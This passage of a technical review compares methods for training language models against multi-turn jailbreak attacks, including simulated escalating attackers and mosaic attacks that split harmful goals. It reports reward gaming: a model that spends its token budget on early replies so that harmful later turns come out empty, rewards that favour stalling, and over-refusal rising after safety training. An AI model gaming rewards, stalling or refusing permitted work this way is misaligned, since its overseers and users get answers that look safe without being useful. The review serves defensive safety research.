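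The training pairs for the defender come from these conversations. In the first round, Guo and colleagues rewrite the harmful replies using a prompt that asks for a safe answer, then sample new continuations from that point. In later rounds the defender is already safer, so they sample several replies from the defender itself. A reward model scores each finished conversation, and the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations form a pair. The defender's loss is the same as REFUEL's, with the whole difference squared. They train the attacker with DPO on its own pairs, using a reward for drawing out unsafe replies and for variety.

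If the defender's own replies all lead to harm, REFUEL's loss can only favour the least harmful of them. Rewriting a reply as a refusal addresses this coverage problem by giving the defender a better reply to learn. But the loss only multiplies the refusal's existing odds. With η = 1 and a reward gap of 0.8, a refusal with odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to the harmful reply ends up at about 2 to 1,000. Progress therefore depends on many updates, a larger η, or the model generalising from particular refusals to refusing harmful requests in general.

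REFUEL uses two independent draws. Picking the extremes instead makes each pair more informative but exaggerates the gap. In the example where the replies lead to harm 60% and 10% of the time, keeping only the pairs that ended differently would raise the average difference from 0.5 to 0.86.

Guo and colleagues use ArmoRM to combine safety and helpfulness in the defender's reward. ArmoRM is an open reward model that rates several qualities and weighs them against each other, and Gao and colleagues used it in their main experiment too. The reward comes at the end of the conversation and is not discounted for the number of turns since the reply. Because it is a single score, a harmful answer at turn 3 followed by a firm refusal at turn 5 lowers the reward only by whatever amount the model deducts for that answer.

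It matters which turns a method trains. REFUEL picks a turn at random, so any early reply may get an update. MTSA, at least in its first round, trains the turns where the defender gave harmful help. An opening reply that looks harmless but leads to trouble is the main reason for using future rewards, yet in MTSA's first round it gets no update of its own unless it is classified as harmful. MTSA's future reward adds information about what happens after the harmful reply or its replacement, such as whether the attacker gets round the refusal on the next try. If the harm came at the last turn, nothing follows, and the method reduces to training on the last reply. Guo and colleagues don't specify how they choose the turns in later rounds.

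The later turns may also offer little to learn from. In eight-turn runs with the final attacker, the average harm rating peaked at turn 3 and then declined. A harmful reply at turn 3 of a five-turn conversation leaves two turns for its consequences to appear.

### What MTSA achieved

Guo and colleagues trained two defenders, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and compared MTSA with two other automated methods after three rounds of each. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also alternates between an attacker and a defender, but fine-tunes the defender on safe answers. HARM generates test cases from a detailed list of risks and probes the model over several turns.

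The first numeric column in the table is the attack success rate of MTSA's own final attacker. BeaverTails consists of single questions, while CoSafe consists of conversations with harmful requests hidden in references to earlier turns. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval measure general ability, and XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lower is better in every column except MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

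| Defender | MTSA's attacker | BeaverTails | CoSafe | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 74.5% | 24.5 | 41.2 | 6.76 | 78.4 | 0.283 |
| Zephyr, HARM | 52.5% | 17.5 | 26.8 | 6.35 | 73.9 | 0.247 |
| Zephyr, MART | 48.5% | 15.5 | 26.8 | 6.46 | 74.8 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, MTSA | 23.5% | 11.5 | 18.8 | 6.78 | 77.5 | 0.231 |
| Llama-2, original | 50.5% | 21.5 | 39.4 | 5.64 | 71.4 | 0.340 |
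| Llama-2, HARM | 39.0% | 16.7 | 24.5 | 5.18 | 64.1 | 0.264 |
| Llama-2, MART | 36.5% | 15.0 | 22.8 | 5.31 | 66.2 | 0.271 |
| Llama-2, MTSA | 24.0% | 10.4 | 15.4 | 5.57 | 70.2 | 0.252 |

MTSA more than halved the attack success rate on both models with very little loss of general ability, while MART and HARM improved safety less and reduced general ability more. The attack tests used 200 harmful goals, which gives each rate a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, so the improvement is far too large to be chance.

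The attack success rates probably understate how often the models still gave harmful help. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A reply with clearly prohibited content that didn't fully meet the attacker's aim got a 4 and counted as a successful defence. The rule is the same for every model, so it affects the absolute rates more than the ranking.

The training and test goals may also overlap. The 200 test goals come from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, 317 of which were in the pool of training goals. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two sets apart. If they drew the test goals at random from all 520 requests, about 120 of them would also have been in the training pool.

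Results on attacks developed outside MTSA are more reassuring. On Zephyr, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and RedQueen's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. The defender hadn't trained against either attack, but they weren't wholly unfamiliar, because MTSA's attacker learned general strategies that Guo and colleagues had drawn from existing multi-turn attacks. The researchers give no figures for MART or HARM on these two attacks.

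On over-refusal, the paper contradicts itself. The XSTest scores in the table fell for both models, which would mean fewer false refusals. In discussing a chart of XSTest results, however, Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase in false refusals and call it modest. They don't specify whether that is a relative increase or one in percentage points, but neither fits with a fall. It seems fair to conclude that false refusals didn't rise dramatically, though not that they went down. (XSTest can't measure every kind of over-refusal in any case.)

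MTSA used moderately more tokens (the word fragments a model processes) than training only the last turn. Training itself took 34% fewer tokens, but MTSA also had to generate new continuations, which raised the total from 1,792 to 2,158. Guo and colleagues report a 17% increase, which is the difference divided by the new total. Relative to the old total, the increase is 20%.

### Whether the future reward made the difference

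MTSA made these two models safer, but it differs from MART and HARM in its attacker, conversations and loss, and it also adds rewritten replies and a future reward. The comparison with MART is especially uninformative about future rewards because, according to Guo and colleagues, MART deals only with single-turn conversations. The "multi-round" in its title refers to rounds of training. MTSA could have beaten it simply by training on longer conversations.

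About two thirds of the improvement came in the first round, which used rewritten replies. This suggests that the data mattered a lot. On Zephyr, the success rate fell from 74.5% to 42.5% in that round, then to 30.5% and 23.5%. On Llama-2, it fell from 50.5% to 32.0%, then to 27.5% and 24.0%. The evidence is weak, though, because first rounds of training often bring the largest gains anyway, and the future reward was used in every round.

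Guo and colleagues compared their loss with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO. They plotted how often each trained model beat the original on safety and on helpfulness, and MTSA did best after three rounds. They measured win rates here rather than attack success rates, and they don't report what data the other methods used, which turns they trained or for how many rounds. If DPO used the same pairs, ranked by how the conversations ended, it also benefited from the future reward, and the result favours only the squared loss. If it used pairs ranked by the immediate reply, both the loss and the reward differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

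A proper test would keep the attacker, the conversations, the rewritten replies and the loss the same, and change only whether the score comes right after the reply or at the end of the conversation. Guo and colleagues came close to this test when they calculated the number of tokens needed to train only the last turn, but they report no attack success rate for it. The best evidence that the future reward itself helps is therefore still the gain of about 2 points in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which measured helpfulness.

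It is also unclear how well the method would work on current models. Both defenders have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. Three quarters of the attacks succeeded against Zephyr before training, which provided many failures to learn from, and a stronger model would provide fewer. If two replies lead to harm 5% and 1% of the time, and the reward depends only on whether harm occurred, 94% of paired rollouts end the same way and provide no training signal.

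## Estimating the future with a learned critic

REFUEL has to complete two conversations each time it compares two replies. A critic trained on many conversations can score a new reply without generating the rest of the conversation.

### Learning from the next turn's estimate

A critic could learn by waiting for each conversation to end and fitting the return that followed each reply. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, doesn't wait. It takes the reward for the current turn and lets the critic's own estimate for the next turn stand in for everything after it:

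target = r_t + γ Q(s_(t+1), a_(t+1))

Here s and a are again the conversation so far and the reply, numbered by turn. Training then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α · [ target − Q(s_t, a_t) ]

The step size α is a small number that the developer sets. Suppose the critic gives a harmless reply at turn 3 a value of −0.2. The reply earns a reward of 0, but the user's next message makes harm look more likely, and the critic's estimate for turn 4 is −0.6. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.54. With α at 0.1, the critic's estimate for turn 3 moves from −0.2 to −0.234 before the conversation ends.

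The critic's estimates for early turns are slow to reflect a bad ending. If a five-turn conversation receives a reward of −1 at turn 5 and 0 before that, and all the estimates start at zero, the first pass through it in order changes only the estimate for turn 5. The second pass also changes the estimate for turn 4, and the estimate for turn 1 doesn't change until the fifth pass. Developers therefore store old turns in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If every conversation went this way, the estimate for turn 1 would settle at −0.656, the same as the discounted return.

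Building estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, because each target contains the chance events of only one turn, but it also passes errors from later turns to earlier ones. If each turn adds a new overestimate of 0.05, the estimate ten turns from the end is too high by about 0.48 at γ = 0.99. *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional-support dialogue, avoids critics partly because such errors can accumulate over long conversations.

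### Guiding a frozen model

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, July 2026) used temporal-difference learning to defend against multi-turn attacks. Its method, Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS), trains critics to choose among the chat model's candidate replies during a conversation. DCGS does not retrain the chat model, so without the critics the model is as vulnerable as before.

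At each turn, the model writes five guesses about what the user wants, each with an instruction for the next reply. One guess might be that the user is a worried parent who wants general safety advice. Another might be that the user is working towards a dangerous dose, with an instruction to decline. An intent critic scores the guesses, and the system draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(score). If there were only two guesses, scored 2 and 1, it would draw the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

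The model then writes five candidate replies based on the chosen guess, and a reply critic helps select one in the same way. This critic learns token values from how much the reward falls when one or two tokens of a reply are masked, and temporal-difference learning passes value back from later tokens to earlier ones. A reply's score is the average value of its tokens.

The intent critic is the component that estimates rewards across future turns. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its value. Its training target uses the average estimate for the guesses that the model proposes at the next turn. The critic therefore predicts what would happen if the unguided model continued from that turn, although in use the critic also guides later turns.

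The reward has two parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- The helpfulness point requires a benign user and a reply that achieves the user's goal, as judged by a language model.
- The harmlessness point goes to any reply that a safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, considers safe.

A good answer to a benign user earns 2, a refusal to any user earns 1, and a harmful answer earns 0. The simulator takes into account whether the user is malicious when it calculates the reward, but the critic's only input is the conversation.

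A harmful reply also ends the simulated conversation, so the model loses the harmlessness points for all later turns. Training therefore strongly pushes the critic to give low scores to anything that leads towards harm. However, the conversation also ends when the model achieves a benign user's goal, so the reward as written favours stalling. A useful answer given immediately earns 2, while a safe but useless reply followed by the useful answer earns 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The system's high completion rates suggest that this did little damage in practice, perhaps because the critics can only choose among replies that the model was already likely to give.

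### The regret critic

A guess that works well with a benign user may be disastrous with an attacker. Belaire and colleagues address this with a robust version of DCGS, which adds a regret critic. For a guess z, its value δ follows the recursion

δ(s, z) = r(s, z) − r_min(s) + γ E[δ(s′, z′)]

where r_min(s) is the lowest reward among the current guesses, and s′ and z′ are the conversation and guess at the next turn. During training, they also add two fixed guesses, one that the user is benign and one that the user is malicious, so that the critics always see both possibilities.

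The robust version draws a guess using the combined score

β Q(s, z) − (1 − β) δ(s, z)

with β at 0.2, the best of the values they tried from 0.1 to 0.9. The minus sign is puzzling. By the definition above, δ is larger for guesses that do better than the worst one, so subtracting it penalizes good guesses. If two guesses earn rewards of 2 and 1 and nothing differs afterwards, their combined scores are −0.4 and 0.2, and the system would pick the worse guess 65% of the time. With a plus sign, it would pick the better one 73% of the time. The robust version did well in tests, so the formula probably contains a slip, or the software defines regret the other way round.

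### What the improvement guarantee promises

Belaire and colleagues prove that, for any number of guesses,

E[Q(s, z)] when the critic guides the choice ≥ E[Q(s, z)] when the model chooses alone

The inequality is strict if there are at least two guesses and the model can propose guesses with different scores. As the number of guesses grows, the distribution of the guided choice approaches the model's original probabilities multiplied by exp(Q) and rescaled. The same distribution solves the KL-penalised training problem, but here sampling approximates it without changing the model.

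But Q in this theorem is the critic's own estimate. The theorem therefore shows only that favouring high-scoring guesses raises the average score, which is true of any scores. Suppose the critic scores two guesses 1 and 0 when their true returns are 0 and 1. Guidance then raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.73 but lowers the average true return from 0.5 to 0.27. In the robust version, Q is the combined score, so the theorem would hold even if the minus sign were a real mistake in the software.

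*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) illustrates this risk with a mathematics model whose training continued with a frozen critic's score as the only reward. The model first overtook ordinary training with verified answers, then lost the gain. DCGS is less exposed to this problem because choosing among five suggestions is much weaker optimisation than retraining a model. But because it only chooses among suggestions, it can't produce a good refusal that the model never suggests.

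### How well DCGS defended

Belaire and colleagues turned single prompts from four public datasets into conversations by having a language model play the user. Simulated attackers started with vague questions and escalated, while benign users worked towards a legitimate request. CARES-18k covers medical questions, and WildJailbreak contains open and disguised attacks along with benign requests. The RedBench subset pairs attacks with harmless requests that sound dangerous. HarmBench has only harmful requests.

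A defence succeeds if the model neither gives harmful help nor tries to assist the attacker. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks defended, followed by the percentage of benign goals completed. The DCGS rows use Zephyr-7B-beta, the small open model that MTSA also trained.

| Method | CARES-18k | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | RedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGS, robust | 62.5 / 95.0 | 68.1 | 69.0 / 90.0 | 64.6 / 95.0 |
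| DCGS, no regret critic | 56.1 / 97.5 | 44.5 | 60.5 / 99.0 | 56.6 / 97.5 |
| CAT | 65.0 / 80.0 | 26.2 | 30.0 / 65.0 | 34.4 / 75.8 |
| DCR | 17.3 / 82.8 | 49.0 | 23.2 / 93.1 | 56.7 / 99.0 |
| TPO | 14.0 / 95.0 | 38.9 | 60.0 / 90.0 | 52.1 / 99.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 2.0 / 45.0 | 13.7 | 56.0 / 20.0 | 15.0 / 63.0 |
| GPT-4o, no added defence | 5.0 / 90.0 | 5.0 | 45.0 / 99.0 | 8.8 / 100.0 |

CAT, a version of Zephyr trained against adversarial inputs, defends slightly better than robust DCGS on CARES-18k, but it completes only 80% of benign goals there and falls far behind on the other datasets. DCR fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, TPO has the model revise its replies using written feedback, and SmoothLLM is designed to disrupt adversarial strings added to a prompt. None of these baselines comes close to robust DCGS across all four datasets, though robust DCGS still failed in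 roughly a third of the attacks.

The table has no row for Zephyr without the critics, so it doesn't show how much they improved that model. Belaire and colleagues also ran a more informative transfer experiment, in which critics built on Zephyr guided GPT-5.4-mini. This is possible because the critics need only the text of GPT-5.4-mini's suggestions.

| GPT-5.4-mini | CARES-18k | WildJailbreak |
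|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 45.9 / 99.0 | 48.3 / 98.0 |
| Medium reasoning | 50.0 / 99.4 | 50.8 / 97.9 |
| No reasoning, with DCGS | 58.1 / 96.0 | 61.3 / 98.5 |
| No reasoning, with robust DCGS | 75.5 / 96.2 | 71.3 / 98.5 |

A gain of almost 30 percentage points on CARES-18k, with a loss of about 3 points in completed goals, is impressive. The medium-reasoning row makes it less likely that extra thinking alone explains the improvement. Still, some of the improvement could come from just asking the model to consider the user's intent. A run that picked one of the five guesses at random would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The reported experiments also don't set γ to zero, so they don't isolate the value of predicting later turns.

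The simulator also judged test replies by the same rules that produced the training reward, so the critics may have learned some of the judge's quirks, an advantage the other defences didn't have. With different safety classifiers in training, the defence rate on CARES-18k ranged from 58.4% to 65.3%, so the method doesn't depend on one classifier. The base model mattered more. With Qwen3.5-9B instead of Zephyr, robust DCGS defended against 72.1% to 89.8% of attacks, although it completed only 85.4% of benign goals on WildJailbreak.

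Training the critics took about six hours on two H100 chips, because it changed only a small scoring network attached to the frozen model. Using them takes more compute, since every turn requires five guesses and five candidate replies.

### Why other methods avoid critics

Critics were once standard in training chat models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplified, trains a critic alongside the policy. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models PPO typically keeps in memory: the policy, the critic, a frozen copy of the policy for the KL penalty, and the reward model. Dropping the critic saves close to half the memory in a run, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training.

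Learned critics are also often criticized as unstable. An untrained critic gives noisy estimates, and the policy learns from them before they become accurate. One remedy is to train the critic alone at first. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which studies dialogue models that choose between answering and asking for clarification, does this for the first 10 of 28 iterations in its version of ArCHer, an earlier critic-based method. *Unlocking the Critic* disputes that critics are inherently unstable and attributes the instability to policy updates that are too large and noisy. DCGS largely avoids the problem because its policy never changes, so the critic only has to learn to evaluate a fixed policy.

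The hardest problem for a critic in dialogue is accuracy. To choose between two replies, it has to predict the difference between their outcomes, which may be small compared with the difference between an easy conversation and a hard one. *When to Ask, When to Answer* notes that a critic can learn the value its two options have in common while predicting almost no difference between them, so its method adds a loss term that fits the difference directly. REFUEL avoids the same problem by fitting only differences. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a similar failure within single replies, where critics could distinguish one reply from another but missed changes in value over the course of a reply.

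Critics may also do poorly on tasks they haven't seen. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs on a task where a model writes code with a simulated collaborator over up to ten rounds. The success rate was 36.2% with a critic that used a new numerical output layer, 40.4% with one that reused the language model's existing word probabilities, and 34.4% with a version of DPO for whole conversations that had no critic.

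Their best critic was also given the correct solution during training. When the solution was withheld from the critic, success fell to 31.2%, worse than using no critic. This matters for DCGS because its critics have to work in live conversations, where the user's purpose is unknown. A critic used only during training could be given a label for whether the simulated user is an attacker, which might make its estimates considerably better.

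A good critic helps a model learn more from each conversation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples. GRPO caught up as the number grew, because larger batches average out noise but can't remove a critic's systematic errors. For agents that worked at a computer's command line for up to 64 turns, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and needed about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO used less compute.

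Those critics also had privileged information, including the tests used for grading, and the agent results come from one training run per setting. If the pattern holds for safety training, critics should be most useful when conversations with a simulated attacker are long and take a lot of compute to generate.

### Discounting over tokens instead of turns

A discounted return can cover the tokens of a single reply instead of later turns. *TRACE* (Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that calculates returns this way, Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure, which is unrelated to the search-agent method also called TRACE. Its training data are 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a rejected one, and include no multi-turn conversations.

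The method uses two frozen models instead of a learned critic. One is the original chat model. The other is a copy from which somebody has removed the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that largely controls whether it refuses. For each token of the safe reply, the score r_j is the log of the token's probability under the original model minus the log of its probability under the altered copy. A high score marks a token that depends on the tendency to refuse. The return from token j is then

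G_j = r_j + λ G_(j+1)

where λ plays the role of γ and equals 0.5. Suppose a refusal begins "I cannot", with scores of 0.6 for "I" and 1.0 for "cannot", and zero for everything after. On immediate scores, "cannot" matters more. The returns are 1.1 for "I" and 1.0 for "cannot", so the opening word gets more weight because it leads into a refusal. Training raises the probability of every token in the safe reply, with more emphasis on those with high returns. At λ = 0.5, a score four tokens later counts for only 6%, so even this look-ahead covers just a few words.

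For the rejected reply, training picks up to ten positions where the current model favours the rejected token most strongly relative to the original model. At each position, it targets that token and the model's most likely alternatives, so that one harmful wording doesn't replace another. A further penalty discourages large changes to the model.

Fengpeng Li and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters against seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations, averaging 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best alternative on each model. Scores on two general-ability tests fell by at most 1.23 points, but on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.

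The discount made a large difference on that model. Average attack success was 43.6% with immediate scores only (λ = 0), 27.1% at λ = 0.5 and 40.3% at λ = 0.9. The researchers chose their settings using the same benchmarks, so the best result probably looks somewhat better than it would on new ones, but similar settings also worked on the other four models.

Some of the comparison figures look miscopied. The seven multi-turn results for the original Qwen-3.5-27B match those for the original Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places. One baseline for Qwen-3.6-27B shares six of its seven results with the same baseline for Llama. These repeats make TRACE's advantage on the two largest models less certain, though they don't affect TRACE's own results.

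Fengpeng Li and colleagues argue that different attacks often lead to similar harmful answers, so a model that learns to avoid an answer should resist many of the attacks that lead to it. They prove a bound on multi-turn risk that depends on how well the training examples cover those answers and how far the learned suppression carries over to longer conversations. They don't measure either quantity, so the evidence that the suppression carries over comes from the attack results.

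Those results suggest that training on single replies can substantially reduce vulnerability to multi-turn attacks. TRACE does not penalize an early reply for harm several turns later, yet it cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 59.9% to 27.1%. It was much less effective against X-Teaming, which still succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. X-Teaming plans and revises its strategy, and it typically used about 70 turns per harmful goal, compared with 3 to 10 for the other attacks.

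## Rewarding every turn, the worst turn or only the last

When a judge scores every reply in a conversation, developers have to turn those scores into a training signal. Four papers from 2026 do this without a critic or a discount factor, each using a different rule. One counts only the last turn, and another combines the worst turn with the average. A third gives more weight to turns where the model behaves inconsistently, and a fourth rewards each reply for how little it adds to the harm.

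### Only the last turn

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, gives a conversation of T turns the reward

R = r(y_T | x_1, y_1, …, x_T)

where x is a user message and y a reply. This is the score of the final reply in light of everything before it. The researchers argue that in most multi-turn attacks the early messages are innocuous and the harmful request comes at the end. Scoring every turn would then fill the total with easy points, and the model would learn to defend only where defending is cheap.

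The argument is weaker for GRPO, which compares several conversations that start from the same prompt. If every conversation gets full marks for its easy turns, those marks raise each conversation's total and the group's average equally, so they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the average. Easy turns can obscure the decisive one only if their scores vary. If the scores of six easy turns varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would add noise of about 0.24 to the total, whereas a failure at the last turn would lower the total by a full point.

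In one test the researchers spread the final reward over all the turns. The model became less safe and refused fewer harmless requests. This gives some support to the last-turn rule, but the test didn't score each turn separately, so it doesn't settle the argument about easy points.

ShallowDefend also has the model write two lines before every reply, one assessing the user's intent and one giving its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. This format is based on earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a reply that opens cooperatively tends to continue that way. Stating the decision early lets it influence the reply that follows, and a simple program can read it.

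In one version of the method, the program also supplies the reward. The final turn earns 1 if it gives the correct decision followed by a reply, and 0 otherwise. The correct decision is REFUSE in a conversation built from a harmful goal and COMPLY in a harmless one. In the other version, a safety classifier judges the final reply, and the model can also redirect the user to something safe instead of refusing or complying. On harmless conversations, this version gives 1 only for a helpful answer. Half of the training conversations are harmless, so a model that refused everything would earn only half of the available reward.

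The researchers also had to limit the length of each reply. When only the whole conversation had a limit, the model learned to use up its token budget on long replies to the easy early turns. Its replies to the hard later turns were then truncated or empty, and an empty reply contains no harmful help. A cap of 2,048 tokens per reply mostly prevents this, but conversations run to seven turns, and six full-length replies would use up the total of 12,288 tokens.

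The paper is unclear about which replies the model is trained on. The main text limits the update to the final reply and treats the earlier ones as context. The appendix describes everything the model generates as trainable, which would give every reply the last turn's score, as GRPO usually does. The appendix's account makes the padding easier to explain, because training on only the last reply would not directly reinforce long early ones.

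The table gives the attack success rate averaged over five test sets, and separately for MHJ, a set of attacks that people wrote. XSB, like XSTest, measures refusals of harmless requests. Lower numbers are better on every measure.

| Model and training | ASR, average | ASR, MHJ | XSTest | XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 40.1% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Decision format, no training | 33.7% | 55.7% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
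| MTSA | 30.8% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 36.5% |
| ShallowDefend, reward from decision | 9.6% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| ShallowDefend, reward from classifier | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.9% | 77.7% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Decision format, no training | 28.2% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| MTSA | 15.2% | 29.1% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| ShallowDefend, reward from decision | 6.6% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
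| ShallowDefend, reward from classifier | 12.4% | 36.9% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Safety improves by a large margin in these results, but over-refusal also rises considerably. On Qwen3-8B, just asking for the decision format accounts for about half of the fall in ASR. The format also matters during training. When the researchers trained the model without the decision line and kept everything else the same, it did worse than the original model on the human-written attacks.

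MTSA scores how a conversation ends after a reply, and here it trained on the same conversations as ShallowDefend. The two methods also differ in output format and training algorithm, so MTSA's weaker results don't show that future rewards are useless. MTSA's result on Qwen3-8B also depended heavily on how the reward gap between paired conversations was scaled. When the researchers normalised the gap, the training target was to multiply the odds of the better reply by only about 2.7, and the model's behaviour didn't change. With the original scale, the target was a shift of about 350 in the log odds, and the method worked.

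The attacks in training and testing were scripted, so the simulated user never changed approach after a refusal. The scripts also put the harmful request at the end, the situation best suited to a last-turn reward.

### The worst turn and the average

Models can give unsafe replies before the last turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models that take images as well as text and tested them on dialogues of up to ten turns, where the risky request could come at any point after a harmless opening. The trained 3-billion-parameter model gave an unsafe final reply in only 2.6% of dialogues but an unsafe reply at some turn in 32.2%, so a reward for the last turn alone would miss most of those failures.

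SaFeR-Steer, released in April 2026, has a judge score every turn and combines the scores as

R = λ · min(r_1, …, r_T) + (1 − λ) · mean(r_1, …, r_T)

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. In a dialogue with nine perfect turns and one harmful turn that scores 0, the mean is 0.9, so the harmful reply lowers it by only 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the minimum and the mean have equal weight, and the combined reward is 0.45. Including the minimum reduces how much good turns can make up for a bad one, while the mean still rewards improvement in the other turns.

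Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, but Hu and colleagues only subtract the average. Averaging rewards over turns shrinks the penalty for a single bad turn, and without the division that penalty isn't scaled back up, so using the minimum reward helps more here than it would in standard GRPO. Every reply in the dialogue gets the same advantage, as in standard GRPO.

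When the team trained the smaller model without the combined reward, the share of dialogues that passed their safety threshold fell from 55.5% to 51.1%, and the share that passed for helpfulness fell from 70.2% to 65.9%. Both fell on all five test sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The team describes the comparison run only as lacking the combined reward, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the minimum. The combined reward had a modest effect compared with the initial supervised training on safe dialogues, whose removal lowered the safety figure by 31 points.

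The full method reduced the share of dialogues with at least one unsafe reply from 82.1% to 32.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 28.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The minimum score is very sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as unsafe, a safe ten-turn dialogue has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The minimum also doesn't reflect how many replies were harmful, whereas the mean does. In SaFeR-Steer, each turn's score is a weighted mix of safety, usefulness and faithfulness to the image and conversation, so the lowest score may belong to a reply that was merely unhelpful. The rule therefore protects against harm only if safety has enough weight.

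### Weighting turns by inconsistency

In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (first version January 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced TAD-Align, which also trains models that take images. They assume that some turns matter more than others for learning. If the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies at the same point in a dialogue, its policy there is unsettled, so training should concentrate on that turn.

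For each dialogue, the model generates eight versions, and a larger model scores the helpfulness h and the safety s of every turn. TAD-Align then computes

U_t = Var(s_t) · exp(−mean(s_t))

α_t = exp(U_t) / Σ exp(U_k)

R = Σ α_t · (β h_t + s_t)

The variance and mean in the first line are taken over the eight versions. U is high when safety scores at a turn are both inconsistent and low. The second line converts the U values into weights that add up to one, and β sets how much helpfulness counts. The weights change only the total, which GRPO still applies to every reply in the dialogue, including those at turns with little weight.

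The exponential term can't take care of turns where the model is consistently unsafe, although Zhu and colleagues say it does. It multiplies the variance, which is zero when all eight versions are equally harmful, so U is zero too, just as it is when all eight are perfectly safe. The practical loss is small, because GRPO couldn't learn which version to prefer from identical scores anyway. But the weighting still doesn't help with the turns where the model fails every time, which most need attention.

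The weights also depend on the scale of the safety score. On a scale from 0 to 1, U never exceeds about 0.16, so no turn can get more than about 17% more weight than another, and the result is close to a plain average. On a scale from 0 to 10, a turn with one perfectly safe version and seven completely unsafe ones would get about 19 times the weight of a turn split evenly between the two.

The next table compares weighting schemes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using eight-turn dialogues from the SafeMT benchmark. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no difference. TAD-Align uses β = 0.1.

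| Training | ASR | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Equal weights | 29.5% | 27.4% | 53.5% |
| Worst turn | 10.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| TAD-Align | 28.1% | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| TAD-Align, β = 0 | 30.0% | 20.8% | 54.1% |
| TAD-Align, β = 1 | 29.9% | 26.7% | 54.1% |
| TAD-Align, β = 10 | 30.0% | 26.2% | 52.9% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 49.1% | 48.0% | 48.7% |

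Zhu and colleagues prefer TAD-Align to the worst-turn rule because it balances helpfulness and safety better. For a developer mainly concerned with attacks, the results favor the worst-turn rule. It cut the ASR to about one in ten, compared with more than one in four for TAD-Align, and its replies were still about as helpful as the original model's. TAD-Align's weights lowered the ASR by only 1.4 points compared with equal weights.

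The weights did improve helpfulness, which is odd for a scheme based on safety scores. Also oddly, raising β, the weight on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 1 lowered the helpfulness win rate from 63.2% to 26.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on helpfulness disrupts the pattern of refusing and then explaining why, which the model learned through supervised fine-tuning on about 500 examples before reinforcement learning began.

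Alternatively, several of these runs may have learned little after that first stage. The runs with equal weights and with β at 0, 1 and 10 all ended with an ASR near 30% and a helpfulness win rate between 21% and 27%, although their rewards differed considerably. If these runs did learn little, the results in the table depend more on which runs happened to train well than on how turns were weighted. Repeating the runs would settle whether this is the case.

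### Rewarding the change in harm

The three rules so far produce one number per conversation, whereas *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) gives each reply its own. The paper deals with mosaic attacks, in which someone splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent separately. Such an attack may have no obviously harmful turn to penalise, so the team measures how far the whole conversation has moved towards the goal.

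After each reply, a judge's harm score Φ_t says how much of the harmful goal the conversation has achieved so far, from 0 to 1. The defender's reward for turn t is

r_t = −1.5 · (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

A reply that advances the attacker's goal by 20 percentage points earns −0.3, and one that adds nothing earns 0. The last reply receives a reward for the final verdict. The verdict distinguishes successful attacks from justified refusals and, in harmless conversations, helpful answers from unnecessary refusals. Including harmless conversations discourages the defender from refusing everything, which La Malfa and colleagues prove is optimal if refusing is always safe and only safety counts.

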